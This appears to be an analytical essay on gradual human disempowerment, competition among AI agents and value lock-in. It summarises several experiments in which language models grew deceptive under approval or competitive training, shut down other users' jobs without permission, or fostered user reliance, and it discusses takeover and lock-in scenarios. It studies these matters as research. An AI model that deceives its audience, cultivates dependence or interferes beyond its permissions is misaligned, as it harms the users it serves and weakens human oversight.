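Davidson asked why the three systems, which start out serving people fairly well, wouldn't keep one another doing so. A rich public could pay for culture it likes and elect governments that protect its property. The paper doesn't really rule this out. Jedlička (2026) similarly objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the paper includes feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it. A strike against automation would be an example of limiting feedback, and it would work best early, while companies still needed the strikers.

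### People may keep their capital

Davidson's main objection was that people who lose their wages would still own capital, as Hanson had said of the upload economy in 1994. They could have AI invest it. If AI systems earned wages, those would probably fall close to running costs too, and governments could tax what was left.

The model in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as people's share of all labor income. By that definition, people have no power once AI does all the work, even if they own every machine.

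Kulveit answered that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it, and Davidson replied that this is already true today. Somebody writing on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Most people in the United States and Canada also had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025. But another commenter noted that these investment restrictions apply to AI systems at least as much as to people. They would concentrate wealth among the humans with access to the best investments rather than take it from humanity as a whole.

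Davidson agreed that wealth could become extremely concentrated. He suggested that the state give everybody some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then not need the government to approve a new payment every year, although they would still need it not to take their capital.

Ownership also doesn't guarantee control. In January 2026, one of the largest US financial institutions announced that it would replace the outside firms that advise it on shareholder votes with its own AI system, according to Fortune's *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* (2026). The people whose money such institutions manage often have little say in those votes. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes giving small shareholders AI representatives. AI could therefore serve either the institution or the investors,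 depending on who instructs it.

### Votes, offices and kings

Davidson also doubted that people in high office would lose power. Like Shulman, he expected truthful AI to warn them, and he thought ordinary citizens were much more likely to lose influence.

Kulveit compared these officials to the British monarch. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the king's name. Centuries ago the king could decide how to spend them, but now he has almost no say. Similarly, an AI that served the US government as an institution might leave officials to rubber-stamp its decisions. If the AI instead served the president personally, it would turn the republic into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expected both citizens and the state to fight that.

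Commenters pointed out that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. If AI systems had to win power the same way, the process would look much more like an ordinary AI takeover. Davidson asked why an AI aligned to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official goals, which include protecting its people. Kulveit's comparison with kings shows that rulers can keep their titles after losing power, but it doesn't explain why loyal AI systems would take that power away.

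Persuasion is a possible explanation. One commenter noted that the French court read Voltaire, whose ideas threatened it, because few writers who flattered the aristocracy were as witty. The commenter expected AI to make good writing so plentiful that people could choose equally entertaining writers who were on their side. Kulveit was less hopeful, because culture largely determines what people want, so whoever produces most of it can change which side people take.

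### An AI adviser for everyone

Shulman's 2021 argument relied on honest AI advisers to governments, and a natural extension is to give every citizen one. The original gradual disempowerment paper recommended something like this, but *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025) argued that it wouldn't be enough, because companies and states would have AI representatives too.

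Kulveit imagined a world in which individuals hold 60 percent of the influence, and corporations and states 20 percent each. If personal AI doubled what individuals could do, while companies and states could afford systems that multiplied their abilities by five, individuals would have 120 units of influence out of 320, or 37.5 percent, although each of them could do twice as much as before. Today a person suing a big company faces human lawyers, whom she might outsmart, but he expected a cheap AI to lose to an expensive one. A company could also design all its AI systems to work together, while the AIs representing citizens would have conflicting instructions.

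He acknowledged that nobody knows how bargaining between stronger and weaker AI systems would turn out. His group had tried to study it but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding. One commenter thought that representatives with similar values could cooperate much better than human negotiators do, so companies wouldn't be the only ones with that advantage.

People must also want good advice. In a discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, one commenter proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which says that an AI that satisfies foolish preferences doesn't make anyone wiser. A man may want to be safe and also want nobody to question his beliefs. If those wishes conflict, his AI can't satisfy both, and he may come to harm even though it did its best to follow them. An AI might save him by overriding the second wish, but it would then be steering him instead of obeying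 him.

One reply, drawing on the strategy-stealing assumption, argued that people who listened to their AI advisers would keep their influence while the rest lost theirs. If only 1 percent listened, human control over the future might fall a hundredfold but not to zero, and the listeners could help others. Davidson, trying to make the best case he could for the paper, argued against this reply that a wise minority could keep all its money and still be outvoted if humanity decided by vote how to use the stars.

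He also imagined that companies might stop offering truthful AI because customers preferred flattery and the truth made the companies look bad. He found his story more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely. He reasoned that employees would want honest systems for their own use, and that an AI that had to be truthful wherever people could check might be truthful elsewhere too.

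### Would people see it coming?

A slow loss gives people time to react. Davidson thought this was a reason to put off much of the work, since people will understand the problem better as it develops and will have AI to help. If everyone were about to lose everything, they would all have a strong reason to prevent it. He guessed that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite solved alignment were about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

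One of the paper's co-authors replied that people may see the loss coming and accept it anyway. A leader might choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let AI act freely after that. If enough leaders did this, others would have to follow to avoid falling behind in the meantime. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might fail because they couldn't agree on how to divide the gains. Davidson objected that the leader could instead hand over to an AI that represented human interests. The leader would give up little by doing so if aligned systems performed almost as well as unaligned ones, but the co-author expected them to perform much worse, which is the alignment tax again.

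In the co-author's example, a leader makes a selfish choice that no intent-aligned AI would prevent, since he gets what he wants. But the example lacks a reason why enough leaders would want to make that choice. David Duvenaud, another co-author, suggests one in the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, where he discusses how growth could shape culture until aligning AI with humanity became unpopular.

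Jedlička expects much more resistance. Customers who believe a sound bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may strike, riot or elect new governments before it does. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity". CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) brought the idea to a general audience in October. Resistance could also go badly, and Jedlička argues only that it would make the future less predictable.

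### What researchers have measured since

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a strict test for permanent disempowerment. People must lose both meaningful influence over where civilization is going and every realistic means of getting it back. Depending on AI isn't enough. The test is useful but hard to apply in advance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that even for military AI, researchers still need a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment, and suggests tracking disempowerment over time to catch it early.

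The available measurements concern individuals. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude for signs that the AI was undermining users' judgment about beliefs, values or actions. The potential for this appeared to be increasing, but that doesn't show that users lost any power over society. The full study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), suggests that selection could link the weakening of individual judgment to a loss of power over society. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems that work alone. If such teams do better work but express values their human members don't really hold, those values will spread with the teams.

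People can also lose the skills they would need to take back control. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites doctors who used AI during colonoscopies for 12 weeks and then found 21 percent fewer adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, when they worked without it. In the paper's mathematical model, learning takes practice and some existing skill, and people forget what they don't use. Skill holds up until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale, then collapses. Doing 20 percent of tasks without AI preserves most of it. The threshold depends on the model's assumptions, so hospitals can't use it to judge when their doctors' skills are at risk, but regular practice without AI would be an easy precaution.

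Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice. Let *ε* be the fraction of a person's behavior that follows the advice. After each round it becomes

(1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*)

where *η* is how much the latest message builds reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. With made-up values of 0.1 and 0.02, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 60 percent of the time after 10 rounds and 77 percent after 20. Drivers experience something similar when they stop checking the directions and, a year later, can't find the way alone.

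The adviser in the model earns a reward each round for the user's approval, a proxy for helping. Whether it cultivates reliance depends on how long the relationship lasts. Suppose cultivating reliance loses the adviser 14.5 points of approval now and gains it one point in every later round. It would gain back only 14 points in a 15-round session, but 15 in a 16-round session. In Oberman's own, more complicated example, the best policy also changes between 15 and 16 rounds. A test with short sessions could therefore miss the problem. Checking each piece of advice could miss it too, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person was going to do anyway.

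Oberman found that wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to encourage the person to rely on it, and that a fixed cap on its influence limits how much control the person can lose. Neither measure restores control the person has already lost. The model leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own, so it probably overstates the danger for them.

Research on whole societies has produced more questions than results. In July 2025, Duvenaud and several co-authors began a series of workshops on what could happen once AI can replace human workers. In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, the organizers concluded that the best plan so far was basically to ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud said that nobody had yet proposed an especially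 plausible path on which human interests would be respected. For the third workshop, in Berkeley in May 2026, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* still asked how political systems could adapt once they no longer needed people.

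## 2025 and 2026: experiments on AI systems that compete

Since 2025, researchers have made language models compete for customers, votes, computing time and survival in small simulated markets. These simulations are a rough substitute for rerunning a society's history with and without competition among its AI systems, which is impossible. Some of the experiments make the models less faithful to their instructions, while in others the models follow their instructions and the outcome is still bad.

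### Training models to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) takes its name from the Moloch of Alexander's essay. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They told the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

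Another language model played the audience of 20 invented characters. For each product, candidate or story, the model in training wrote two texts, and each character commented on both and chose one. One training method taught the model to imitate the texts that most characters preferred. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the characters' comments. El and Zou then had each trained model compete with its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and used a separate model to check the texts for deception.

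In the table, the first figure in each pair is for imitation alone and the second is for text feedback. The checker looked for deceptive selling in the pitches and for invented figures in the speeches and posts.

| Setting and model | Choices won against the untrained model | Texts flagged before training | Texts flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | 50.1% / 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
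| **Sales, Llama** | 56.3% / 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.4% / 2.6% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 52.4% / 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.0% / 7.2% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 54.2% / 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% / 6.4% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 55.4% / 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.0% / 4.8% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 52.8% / 52.4% | 7.8% | 6.6% / 5.5% |

El and Zou summarize these results in three pairs of figures. A 6.3 percent gain in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and a 7.5 percent gain in engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. Only the engagement pair comes from a single trained model, Qwen with text feedback. The sales pair combines Llama's results from two training methods, and the election pair combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. Llama with text feedback, taken alone, gained 5.9 points in sales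 with 14.0 percent more deception, and 4.9 points in votes with 26.2 percent more disinformation.

The individual results are more mixed than the summary suggests. When Qwen learned by imitation, its deceptive sales pitches rose by more than half, but only from 9 to about 15 in 1,024, and its sales barely increased. Llama invented figures in its social media posts less often as the posts became more popular.

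Deception also can't explain most of Llama's extra sales, unless the checker missed a lot of it. The checker flagged only 2.4 percent of Llama's pitches after imitation training. Even if all of those had won, instead of the half that ordinary pitches would have won, they would account for little more than one of the six points gained. A seller who discarded the flagged pitches would therefore have kept most of the advantage.

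One trained model invented a silicone case for a watch, which is plainly false. But the disinformation check looked only for numbers that weren't in the source. It caught a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but it probably missed false claims without numbers, and it would have flagged a true figure that the model drew from elsewhere.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. They report that the results support their findings, but the support is partial. The harmful behaviors they checked for increased in 18 of 20 comparisons with the original characters but in only 13 of 20 with the new audience, where election disinformation didn't change on average. Populist language (phrases such as "take back") increased every time with both audiences, so that result looks the most dependable.

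### Whose fault is the sales pitch?

This is mainly proxy-optimizing misalignment. The instructions called for a truthful pitch that sells, but training rewarded only the audience's approval, and the models' pitches shifted toward what the audience approved of. A seller with no rivals could have trained a model the same way, because both pitches in each training comparison came from the same model.

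Competition gives sellers a reason to do the training. If a rival's new model wins 56 percent of customers, a seller who refuses to train one will lose business. But the experiment doesn't include this loss of business, so it doesn't show honest sellers going bankrupt or dishonest ones expanding.

Better intent alignment would help only if the seller really wanted truthful pitches. If she asked for them just to satisfy her lawyers, the model gave her what she wanted.

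Other experiments found the same drift in more direct contests. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training a model to get better deals for itself as a buyer or seller also made it less honest, although nobody rewarded deception. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding for work rewrote their own strategies after each contest. Across 50 scenarios, they became more deceptive even where honest strategies could have succeeded, and they won bids without getting better at the job. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that rule-breaking can also spread, since agents that began well aligned copied others that had gained from it.

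### One agent each, or one for everyone

The models in those experiments became less faithful. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether agents can do harm while each serves its own user. It compared giving several users one shared agent with giving each user a separate agent. The experiments tested up to five recent models in 77 scenarios, in which the users shared a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a project, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The users' wishes conflicted, but a sensible compromise was available.

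The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order, when separate agents could send one another messages.

| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| **Code queue** | Value of code added in time, compared with the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
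| **Clinic** | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

In the group orders, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The shared agent honored it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Ruthless loyalty doesn't explain most of these large losses. In the clinic, many agents failed the patient they worked for. When Opus 5's agents missed an urgent patient's deadline, they had usually booked a later day instead of moving someone's routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on what it learned from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 71 to 95 percent, well above the shared agent's 84 percent. A failure that a few lines of instruction can fix probably came from poor judgment, not from a conflict of interest between patients.

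The group orders also failed for a mundane reason. In at least 94 percent of the completed orders, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request, but it often checked out before the message reached its working context. The researchers reran the failed orders with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5's agents then followed the request 73 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent in reruns without the block.

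The computing budget comes closer to a conflict of interest. Models from OpenAI and Alibaba shut down or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually finished more valuable work overall, so an agent that interfered with others' jobs could still help the group. Many other agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

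Critch and Christiano had disagreed about whether AI would help rivals bargain. In this experiment, agents that could talk got much more value from the budget than agents that couldn't (30 percent of the possible value compared with 7 percent, for Opus 5), but still less than half of what a single agent achieved. Teams of four and eight did better than the single agent when they had a leader that had no jobs of its own and was told to rank everybody's jobs by value. This helps only where somebody has the authority to appoint a leader.

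A shared agent differs from separate agents both in serving everyone and in knowing what everyone wants. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the loss comes from agents serving different users and how much from their not knowing what the other users want. It would help to also test teams of agents that see every request but serve one user each, and teams of agents that serve the whole group but see only one request each.

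### Copying the winners

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a market in which agents multiplied by doing well, unlike those in *Worse Together*. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their written instructions, solved problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent that had a reworded version of the instructions used by one of the five most profitable agents.

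In two markets, every agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other charged them one unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote and had no fine for mistakes. In a third population, which had no money, the researchers chose at random which agents to remove and which to copy. They ran each version ten times.

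| Population | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens used, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| **Fines for mistakes** | 37%, then 94% | 312, then 443 |
| **Charges for tokens** | 37%, then 10% | 309, then 160 |
| **Chance** | 38%, then 67% | 310, then 383 |

In the second market, an agent that wrote 309 tokens a round lost 209 units each round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Agents that didn't write out their working lasted longer. In eight of the ten runs, every survivor descended from a single founder. One surviving instruction began "You are a silent calculator". Correct answers disappeared, even though nobody had selected against them, because this model needs to write out its working to get them and doing so was expensive.

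This is much closer to the second town than to reward hacking. The agents couldn't have been gaming the payment rule, because nobody told them what it was or how they had done. The arithmetic would have stayed accurate if customers had refused to pay for wrong answers. Making the agents more obedient wouldn't have helped, because an agent that skips its working after being told to stay silent is already following its instructions.

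Accuracy rose in the control population, which was governed by chance. The rise could have been luck, or the model that reworded the instructions may have tended to make them more careful. In the terms of Price's equation, copying may have raised accuracy, while selection in the token market lowered it by much more.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, applied selection to the instructions people give AI models. They simulated 512 users, each of whom chose one of three models and told it to act either for the group or selfishly. The models wrote strategies that fit these instructions, and the strategies played games about sharing. After each generation, users compared their earnings with another user's and tended to copy the model and instruction of whoever had earned more. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each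 game and group size, with 2,000 generations in each run.

In one game, each player can keep a unit of money or contribute it to a fund that doubles it and divides it equally. A contributor gets back half of the unit in a group of 4, but only 3 percent in a group of 64. In the other games, players harvest a resource that regrows or pay to prevent a disaster. The table shows the average over the last 100 generations. Welfare is on a scale from 0 percent (the worst possible total) to 100 percent (the best).

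| Game | Groups of 4: users choosing the group / welfare | Groups of 64: users choosing the group / welfare |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared fund** | 40% / 65% | 11% / 4% |
| **Preventing a disaster** | 18% / 57% | 9% / 23% |
| **Shared resource** | 56% / 91% | 19% / 15% |

The agents broadly did as their users asked, yet in large groups the outcome of the first game was still close to the worst possible. This is good evidence that faithful agents and imitation among users are enough to produce a bad result. But the users resemble Alexander's fish farmers more than his rats, since a rule that made everyone contribute would benefit them all. Willis and colleagues also assumed that users copy whoever earns more, and found that the results depended on how strongly users copied.

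Selection can also favor cooperation. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated two-player game. Populations of 12 then evolved until one type of strategy had taken over, with 500 runs for each combination of model, prompt style and starting conditions. When every move was carried out as intended, aggressive strategies took over less often than chance would predict in every case, even when they started with 8 of the 12 places. When a tenth of moves went wrong at random, aggressive strategies took over more often than chance would predict in 6 of 24 cases, all with strategies written by Google's Gemini models.

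Group size may explain why this result differs from the one in Willis and colleagues' large groups. A player facing one opponent can punish a cheat by withdrawing cooperation, but in an anonymous group of 64, doing so punishes everybody. The two experiments also used different rules for copying, so group size may not be the whole explanation.

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated hunter-gatherers who could hunt together, share food, rob one another and have children. Each run began with eight agents, two of each moral type, and lasted up to 80 steps. Children inherited their parent's type exactly. Selfish agents had living descendants at the end of 4 of the 20 runs, while agents who cared about everyone had them at the end of 12. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes attacked one another.

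Part of this result follows from the experiment's design. Newborns usually needed food from a parent, and the researchers defined the selfish type as one that has children but doesn't look after them. A more calculating selfish type that fed its own children and robbed other agents' children might have done better.

### Following values over many generations

None of these experiments shows what happens to terminal values in the long run. In three of the studies, language models supplied the competing agents or strategies, and selection acted on written instructions or attitudes while the underlying networks stayed the same. We don't know whether those networks have terminal values, but if they do, every copy presumably still has them.

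The experiments are also too short or too simple to reveal weak selection. Pilgrim and colleagues' token market replaced about 50 agents per run, enough to renew the population two and a half times. If two types of agent started in equal numbers and one grew 1 percent faster per round, the faster type would hold 56 percent of the places after 25 rounds. That is about one extra agent in 20, too few to distinguish from luck. Willis and colleagues ran far more generations, but users could choose between only two attitudes, so no new value could appear.

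A better experiment would track what owners want separately from what their agents do. Several hundred AI managers could run simulated care homes, each for an owner who says how much staff time should go to conversation that earns no money. Researchers would train some managers to follow their owners' wishes and check that they do so, and train others on a satisfaction score. In half the populations, new homes would copy the owner's policy and the manager from profitable homes, while in the rest they would copy both from homes chosen at random.

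Suppose the residents' share of staff time for conversation fell from 9 percent to 3. These invented figures show two ways it could happen:

| | Owners ask for | Residents get |
|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 10% | 9% |
| **At the end, after selection among owners** | 4% | 3% |
| **At the end, after managers pursue the score** | 10% | 3% |

If owners' requests shrank only where profitable homes were copied, that would be selection-driven value loss. If requests held steady but managers trained on the score delivered less and less, that would be proxy-optimizing misalignment. The gap between what owners requested and what managers delivered might also widen fastest where score-trained managers were copied for their profits, as Hendrycks would expect. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) makes a similar prediction with a model in which selection increases both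 deception and real ability if deceiving evaluators helps an AI reproduce.

An experiment would also need to let owners' wishes change in ways the researchers hadn't listed. *TerraLingua* (2026) offers a starting point, since its agents have limited food and lifespans and pass on personality traits with small mutations.

The experiment should end with a period in which nobody can gain by growing. Some owners would have asked their managers to save everything and pay for conversation later, as Shulman's Eudaimonians would, while others would have wanted growth for its own sake. The two groups' homes would look the same during the competition. Once it stopped, researchers could see how much of the wealth the patient owners still held, and whether the instruction to spend it on the residents was still intact after all the copying.

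## 2004 to 2026: restraining competition without locking values in

The care-home experiment would end with researchers switching off the competition. Nobody can do that for the world, and anyone who could would be alarmingly powerful. In 2004, Bostrom proposed a singleton, a power with no rivals. To stop selection permanently, it would have to control who may create new minds, copy themselves or own weapons, because any group that escaped the rules could restart the competition. The same control would also let it enforce bad rules permanently.

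Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values controls the future and nobody can revise those values. It is the main worry in the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, according to Hanson's 2022 review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. If the governments of 1800 had locked in their values, slavery might still be legal in much of the world.

Waiting until people are wiser is also risky. Assadi points out that competition can change what people want, so if they later get a chance to stop it and choose their future, they will choose with the altered values. A society could therefore lock in its values too early, while they are immature, or too late, after they have eroded.

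### Keeping values for a billion years

Rulers who wanted their wishes to last have had to rely on written instructions and successors, but documents get lost and successors disagree. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all human work) could remove both problems by letting people preserve detailed values perfectly and build institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

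The first step is to store the values digitally and keep several copies. Suppose a record of an institution's values takes up a quadrillion bits, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. Once a year, a computer compares the copies and restores each bit to the value most of them agree on. With three copies, about 3,000 wrong bits would remain after each yearly check. With five, about one would remain per century. With nine, the chance of any wrong bit remaining in a billion years would be about 1 in 8,000. These invented figures assume that errors occur independently in each copy, so they don't cover a saboteur or a software fault that changes every copy at once.

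Even a perfect record won't cover questions its writers didn't foresee. But the founders could store an AI system that understood what they wanted, or uploads of themselves, and future officials could start a fresh copy whenever a new question came up. Deleting each copy afterward would keep its experiences from gradually changing its opinions.

The institution would also need to enforce the values it had stored. Human dictators depend on generals who may rebel and heirs who may hold different values. AI systems needn't age or die, and the institution could reset any whose values began to drift. If they were aligned with the stored values, they could run its ministries and army and check each new system for loyalty. The institution might still lose a war, so *AGI and Lock-in* considers one that starts with the support of most of the world's economic and military power.

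All of this depends on alignment, because the enforcers might otherwise pursue goals their founders didn't choose. But aligned enforcers would enforce whatever their founders had chosen, so progress on alignment makes a tyranny as durable as a decent government.

### Would competition still change values?

If agents can pass on their values perfectly, competition may stop shaping those values. Rivals could still gain and lose resources, but no one would have to change their values to keep up. Shulman's Eudaimonians need something like this, since their plan works only if the instruction to create good lives survives until the competition ends.

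The main reason for doubt is that competitors can't just copy themselves. They have to design better successors, and it takes effort to check that a smarter mind with a new design still wants what its makers want. Suppose a careful lineage of AI systems spends 2 percent of its resources in each generation on these checks, and they always work. A careless lineage with the same values skips them, and 5 percent of its successors in each generation end up with other aims. The checks are clearly worth it. After 100 generations, the careful lineage has 13 percent of what it would have had without spending on checks, while agents with the original values in the careless lineage have only 0.6 percent of what they would have had without drift.

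A third lineage wants its successors to be powerful and doesn't care what they want. It has no reason to check their values and doesn't count a change in them as a loss, so it ends up about seven and a half times richer than the careful lineage.

Much then depends on how few resources the checks can use. If they took a millionth of the careful lineage's resources, it would fall only 0.01 percent behind over the same period. So small a share seems plausible for an AI that is taking stars apart for energy, since it could check each successor thousands of times using very little of what it has. It might also need to work out the theory of alignment only once.

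But checking a mind's values may get harder as minds get smarter. A superintelligence could probably tell whether a human-level mind shared its values, but it might struggle to do so with another superintelligence. A neural network redesigning itself might not know how its weights produced its goals. If every new design posed a new alignment problem, every generation would face the alignment tax, and competition would keep favoring agents that avoided it.

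A singleton wouldn't necessarily end competition, because its departments could still compete for staff and budgets. One benefit of continued drift would be that an AI that wanted only paperclips would find it just as hard to keep that goal. People in such a world couldn't expect any particular instruction to survive. They might do better to pass on what they can, as parents do, and create successors whose lives they would be glad of even without further control.

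### Assadi's ways out

Each of Assadi's three escapes from competition (world government, strong cooperation or strong defenses) would require a different amount of control over other people.

Existing global bodies are far from being a government. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it finds that a country is trying to build weapons, but it has no force to stop them. A world government might instead come from conquest, if one country's economy suddenly outgrew everyone else's. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of world output to about 15 percent, and suggests a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 percent to 95.

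The comparison is too generous. Britain's output rose about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same gain would take a country from 15 percent of world output to about 76 percent. Wealth may not be enough for conquest either. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, but nuclear weapons and artillery within range of Seoul make it far more influential than that figure suggests. The government would also have to last. If it broke up after a million years, competition could resume with most of Earth's habitable future still ahead.

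Cooperation can work without a central power. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, faced much the same problem as the fish farmers in Alexander's essay. They limited the number of licenses, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for each boat's starting spot. Every day each boat moved to the next spot, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers enforced the system themselves. Countries cooperated in a similar way when they agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

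Powerful AI might make agreements easier, but Assadi doubts the common view that AI systems will coordinate almost perfectly by reading one another's code. If future systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more about one another from that code than we learn about each other from brain scans. Better technology could also make deception easier.

Strong enough defenses would let societies keep their ways of life without any agreement between them. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans kept theirs partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. The expansion of space might eventually protect people in the same way, because in some tens of billions of years it will carry groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. Until then, a society that wanted to live inefficiently might have to wait. Good defenses would also protect the worst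 societies, so if someone filled a well-defended galaxy with suffering minds, nobody could get in to help them.

Assadi stops short of recommending an attempt to escape. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to stop competition may not achieve much.

### Hanson's case against steering our descendants

In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson objects to the attempt itself, arguing that we should leave our artificial descendants free to adapt to new worlds and choose what they become. He thinks the world would be better if fear had not held back nuclear energy, genetic engineering and other technologies, even with a few more accidents.

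Hanson argues, in part, that human values will change too. Even if our distant descendants were all biological humans, they would probably have values we would find strange and be far more powerful than we are. He denies that AI descendants are much more likely than human ones to kill people and seize their property, or to want things that would make the future worthless. If he is right, singling out AI is mostly favoritism toward our own kind.

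His claim about violence is easier to dispute than his claim about values, because people who fear AI have specific reasons for expecting it to be more dangerous, such as Christiano's worry that training will select systems that hide their aims. On values, Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarizes a core argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. They argue that we can predict little about what a mind will want in new circumstances from knowing how evolution or training shaped it. Since evolution shaped humans, this argument applies to them too.

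Carlsmith considers what follows if values even slightly different from ours would produce a worthless future when something powerful enough pursued them to the limit. Humans also differ from one another. Some would be content with a universe of people having blissful experiences in simulations, while others think a life without contact with reality lacks something essential. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, whereas negative utilitarians want only to prevent suffering and, at the extreme, might prefer an empty universe. Each group would then have reason to fear the other almost as much as a paperclip-maximizing AI. Taken far enough, the argument implies that each person can trust only themselves, and perhaps only their present self, since a book or a love affair might change their values.

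Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and expects that many humans with such power would do far better than paperclips. The argument would be weaker if people's values converged as they thought more carefully, or if small differences in values mattered less. But it is a serious problem for anyone designing a permanent authority, because fewer people could be trusted to choose the authority's values the more exactly those values have to be right.

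Hanson's premise can also support more control. If ordinary cultural change would eventually lead to a future we would find worthless, people who care about that future have a reason to limit the change, in humans as well as AI. Hanson would rather accept the change, so the disagreement is partly about how much say people today should have over the future.

### Rot and tyranny

Hanson also argues that large systems rot. Organisms age, and firms, legal codes and software get more tangled and harder to fix. Rivals normally replace those that rot, but a world government would have no rivals, so its performance might keep getting worse.

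Decay may not protect against lock-in, because a decaying government with no rivals could survive. Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its rulers would have no other country to show them that a better way of life was possible. Avoiding all change might even make it more stable. Error-correcting codes could add to the problem by preserving a government's aims perfectly while its competence declined.

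In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith listed ways that restraining competition could go wrong. The controls might not work, because they would take great foresight and because selection acts at many levels, from whole states down to the habits of one office. They might also work but have bad results. People who call for central control tend to picture their favorite version of it, but they might get a totalitarian state, or something like a guild that keeps newcomers out and gets lazy. Even a kind government might end experiment and learning. He compared the worst case to the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said one of them would overthrow him.

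### Four partial remedies

Milder measures would each stop some competition and leave the rest alone. All of them also give somebody new power.

| Remedy | Competition it removes | Power it creates |
|---|---|---|
| **Taxes and subsidies** | Selection among the taxpayers of one country | Officials decide which ways of life deserve support |
| **Property rights in space** | The race to reach unclaimed stars first | Someone divides up the stars and controls launches |
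| **Bans on certain kinds of agent** | Contests with agents that can't be bought off | Inspectors examine new minds and forbid some of them |
| **Treaties that can be revised** | Whatever the parties agree to limit | The parties, and whoever holds their deposits, can punish cheats |

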